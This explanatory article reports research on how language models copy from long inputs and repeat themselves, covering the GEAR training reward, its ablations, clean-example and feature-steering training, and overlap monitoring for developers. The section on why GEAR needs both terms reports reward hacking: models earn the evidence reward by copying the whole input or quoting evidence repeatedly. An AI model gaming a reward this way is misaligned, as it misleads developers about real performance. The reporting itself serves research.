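| Training | RULER: overlap | RULER: trace length | LongBench-v2: overlap | LongBench-v2: trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 4,290 tokens | 24.9% | 5,657 tokens |
| Accuracy only | 35.7% | 2,808 tokens | 27.2% | 4,677 tokens |
| Accuracy and key evidence | 36.6% | 5,727 tokens | 28.5% | 6,833 tokens |
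| GEAR | 27.0% | 2,066 tokens | 22.6% | 3,989 tokens |

On RULER, GEAR lowered the overlap from 35.7% to 27.0% and shortened the traces by about a quarter. Because the traces were also shorter, the total amount of matching text fell by roughly 44%, more than the change in overlap alone suggests. On LongBench-v2, which contains questions about real texts, training on accuracy alone made the model copy slightly more than before.

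These figures use the same 3-gram measure as the reward, so a model could improve them by rewording text it would otherwise have copied. Rewording is probably not the whole explanation, because the traces also became shorter. Results for 10-grams, or for the grounding ratio after training, would have been better evidence that the models had become more selective. A comparison with a simple penalty on long traces would also have helped, because some of the accuracy gain may come from finishing before the token limit.

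### Why GEAR needs both terms

In all three models, rewarding the use of key evidence without penalising distractors led to a lower average score than accuracy-only training. The 9B model lost 5.1 points with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and 8.3 with inputs of up to 128,000. The 35B model's traces on *RULER* also became about twice as long. Fang and colleagues explain that a model can earn this reward by copying the whole input, which includes the key evidence. It can also earn it by quoting the same evidence repeatedly, because the overlap rate counts every match.

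The 9B model did worse with the penalty alone, averaging 72.0 compared with 78.5 for accuracy-only training. The team suggests that a penalty alone discourages the model from using the input at all, even to quote it usefully.

The score also depends on the balance between the terms. When both had a weight of 0.1, the 9B model scored 78.4 and lost its advantage over accuracy-only training. A stronger penalty of 0.5 lowered the score much less, to 80.5. The researchers compared these settings on the same tests used for the main results, so the figures for the best setting may be slightly too high.

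The evidence comes from a single model family, and Fang did part of the work as an intern with the Qwen team. The method needs labelled evidence only during training, so users of a trained model don't have to mark anything in their documents. But the method is hard to apply to questions that depend on every row of a table, because almost the whole table is then key evidence. None of the five tests focused on tables.

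### Training on clean long examples

A simpler approach is to train a model on long examples that contain no repetition. Zhang and colleagues tried this because their byte-level model often repeated itself. On one long task in Chinese, training on 200 clean examples with long inputs cut the rate of repetition from 20% to 0%.

The samples were tiny. The original Qwen3.8-27B had repeated itself in two of ten attempts at this task and in none of three in a smaller check. Even if the true rate had stayed at 20%, ten attempts would have contained no repetition about 11% of the time. In a second test, repetition on English inputs fell from two attempts in ten to one after training on 513 long Chinese examples, a difference that could easily be chance. The study also measured self-repetition and did not check how much of the output came from the input.

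The same project shows that such training can also make a model less accurate. The team collected 61,600 of the model's own responses and classed 11.9% as bad, mostly because they repeated themselves or ran into the output limit. They then trained the model to prefer clean responses to bad ones. The share of bad responses fell to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. When the team trained the model on short, correct responses before this preference training, accuracy was 92.7%.

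A further round lowered the share of bad responses to 0.2%, but mainly because the model had almost stopped reasoning. Of 252 reasoning traces, 211 were shorter than 60 characters. The team had chosen the shortest clean responses as good examples, so the model learned to be brief. Anyone training a model to copy less would need to watch for the same side effect. GEAR also shortened the traces, but accuracy rose.

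### Why not switch repetition off inside the model?

Disabling copying heads nearly eliminated prompt echoes in small models, but those heads also help with useful copying. *Qwen-Scope* reduced sudden switches to the wrong language by training the model to keep its internal features for that language less active. It did not use this method against endless loops because the features linked to them are also active in useful repetition.

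Researchers strengthened a model's repetition features during training to produce bad examples. For each training question, the model wrote several normal responses and one with these features strengthened. That response tended to loop and earn a low score, so the model learned to avoid loops. Ordinary training rarely teaches this because normal responses seldom loop.

In tests on three Qwen3 models with about 10,000 separate prompts, the method quickly reduced endless repetition to a very low level, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The effects on other abilities were mixed. The largest model's score on school mathematics in several languages rose from 76.6 to 82.4, compared with 77.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The middle model's score for following instructions fell from 71.0 to 69.0, compared with 70.4 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

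These results concern self-repetition. Artificial bad examples may be less necessary for reducing repetitive copying, because models already copy heavily in ordinary responses to long inputs. GEAR penalizes this copying, which accuracy-only training does not do.

### What users and developers can do

Three practical steps follow from the research, but their effect on input copying is inferred.

Developers can reduce the input to the relevant text before the model answers. All seven models in Fang's study copied less when the input was shorter, and in separate tests, having a model recite the key evidence and then answer from it alone improved accuracy. Neither result shows that shortening a particular document prevents copying, but both make it a sensible first step. The selection may leave out something important, so with a table, filtering by exact conditions is safer than searching for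 similar text. For a question about deliveries in Leeds, a developer can keep only the rows in which the city is Leeds. Moving the instruction may also help, since its position in the prompt affected the results in the JPMorgan study.

**Use code to calculate over tables.** A model doesn't need to read 5,000 rows to count some of them. It can see the column headings and a few sample rows, then write a short program that goes through the whole table. For the number of lamps delivered in Leeds, the program would do this:

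> count the rows where City = "Leeds" and Item = "Lamp" and Status = "Delivered"

On the four-row delivery log from earlier, the result is 2. The program works the same way on a much longer table, and because the model doesn't need to go through the table itself, it has no reason to write out the rows. The result can still be wrong if the model picks the wrong column or if some rows say "Complete" instead of "Delivered", so it helps to print a few matching rows and check them. No one seems to have measured whether using a program reduces copying.

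**Stop responses that keep copying.** Developers who can see the reasoning trace as the model writes it could monitor the overlap:

1. Before the model starts, collect all the ten-token runs in the input.
2. Every 1,000 tokens, calculate what share of the ten-token windows in the newest part of the trace occur in that collection.
3. If the share stays above 40% for several checks in a row, stop the response and try again with a shorter input.

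The threshold comes from DeepSeek-V3.2's responses to the 64,000-token arithmetic problems. Stopping every response with an overlap of at least 40% would have lost 12 right answers and cut short 109 wrong ones. But those figures come from finished traces from one model on one task. A model may quote a lot at the beginning and then solve the problem, so the rule should wait for several checks before stopping a response. Developers would also have to switch the rule off when users ask for a copy. They can't use it with models that show only a summary of their reasoning, where the main option is a limit on output length.

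Existing software such as vLLM can limit the length of a reasoning trace and can end a response when the same pattern of tokens repeats a set number of times. The second feature would catch the model that wrote "hldjac" thousands of times. But it checks only the output, so it could miss a model that copies a long input document once.

In the closest test of such a safeguard, Zhang and colleagues added one against loops to an earlier byte-level model and gave the model 198 difficult science questions. The first version blocked short repeats as the model wrote. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.6% with reasoning switched on, but fell from 60.6% to 53.0% with it off. The safeguard was active in 41% of steps, because short repeats are common in normal English and in code.

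A later version of the safeguard stepped in only after repetition had continued for 1,024 steps. With reasoning on, each of the three versions led to 120 correct answers out of 198, while the original Qwen model got 170 right. Stopping loops gave the model a chance to finish, but many of its finished answers were still wrong.
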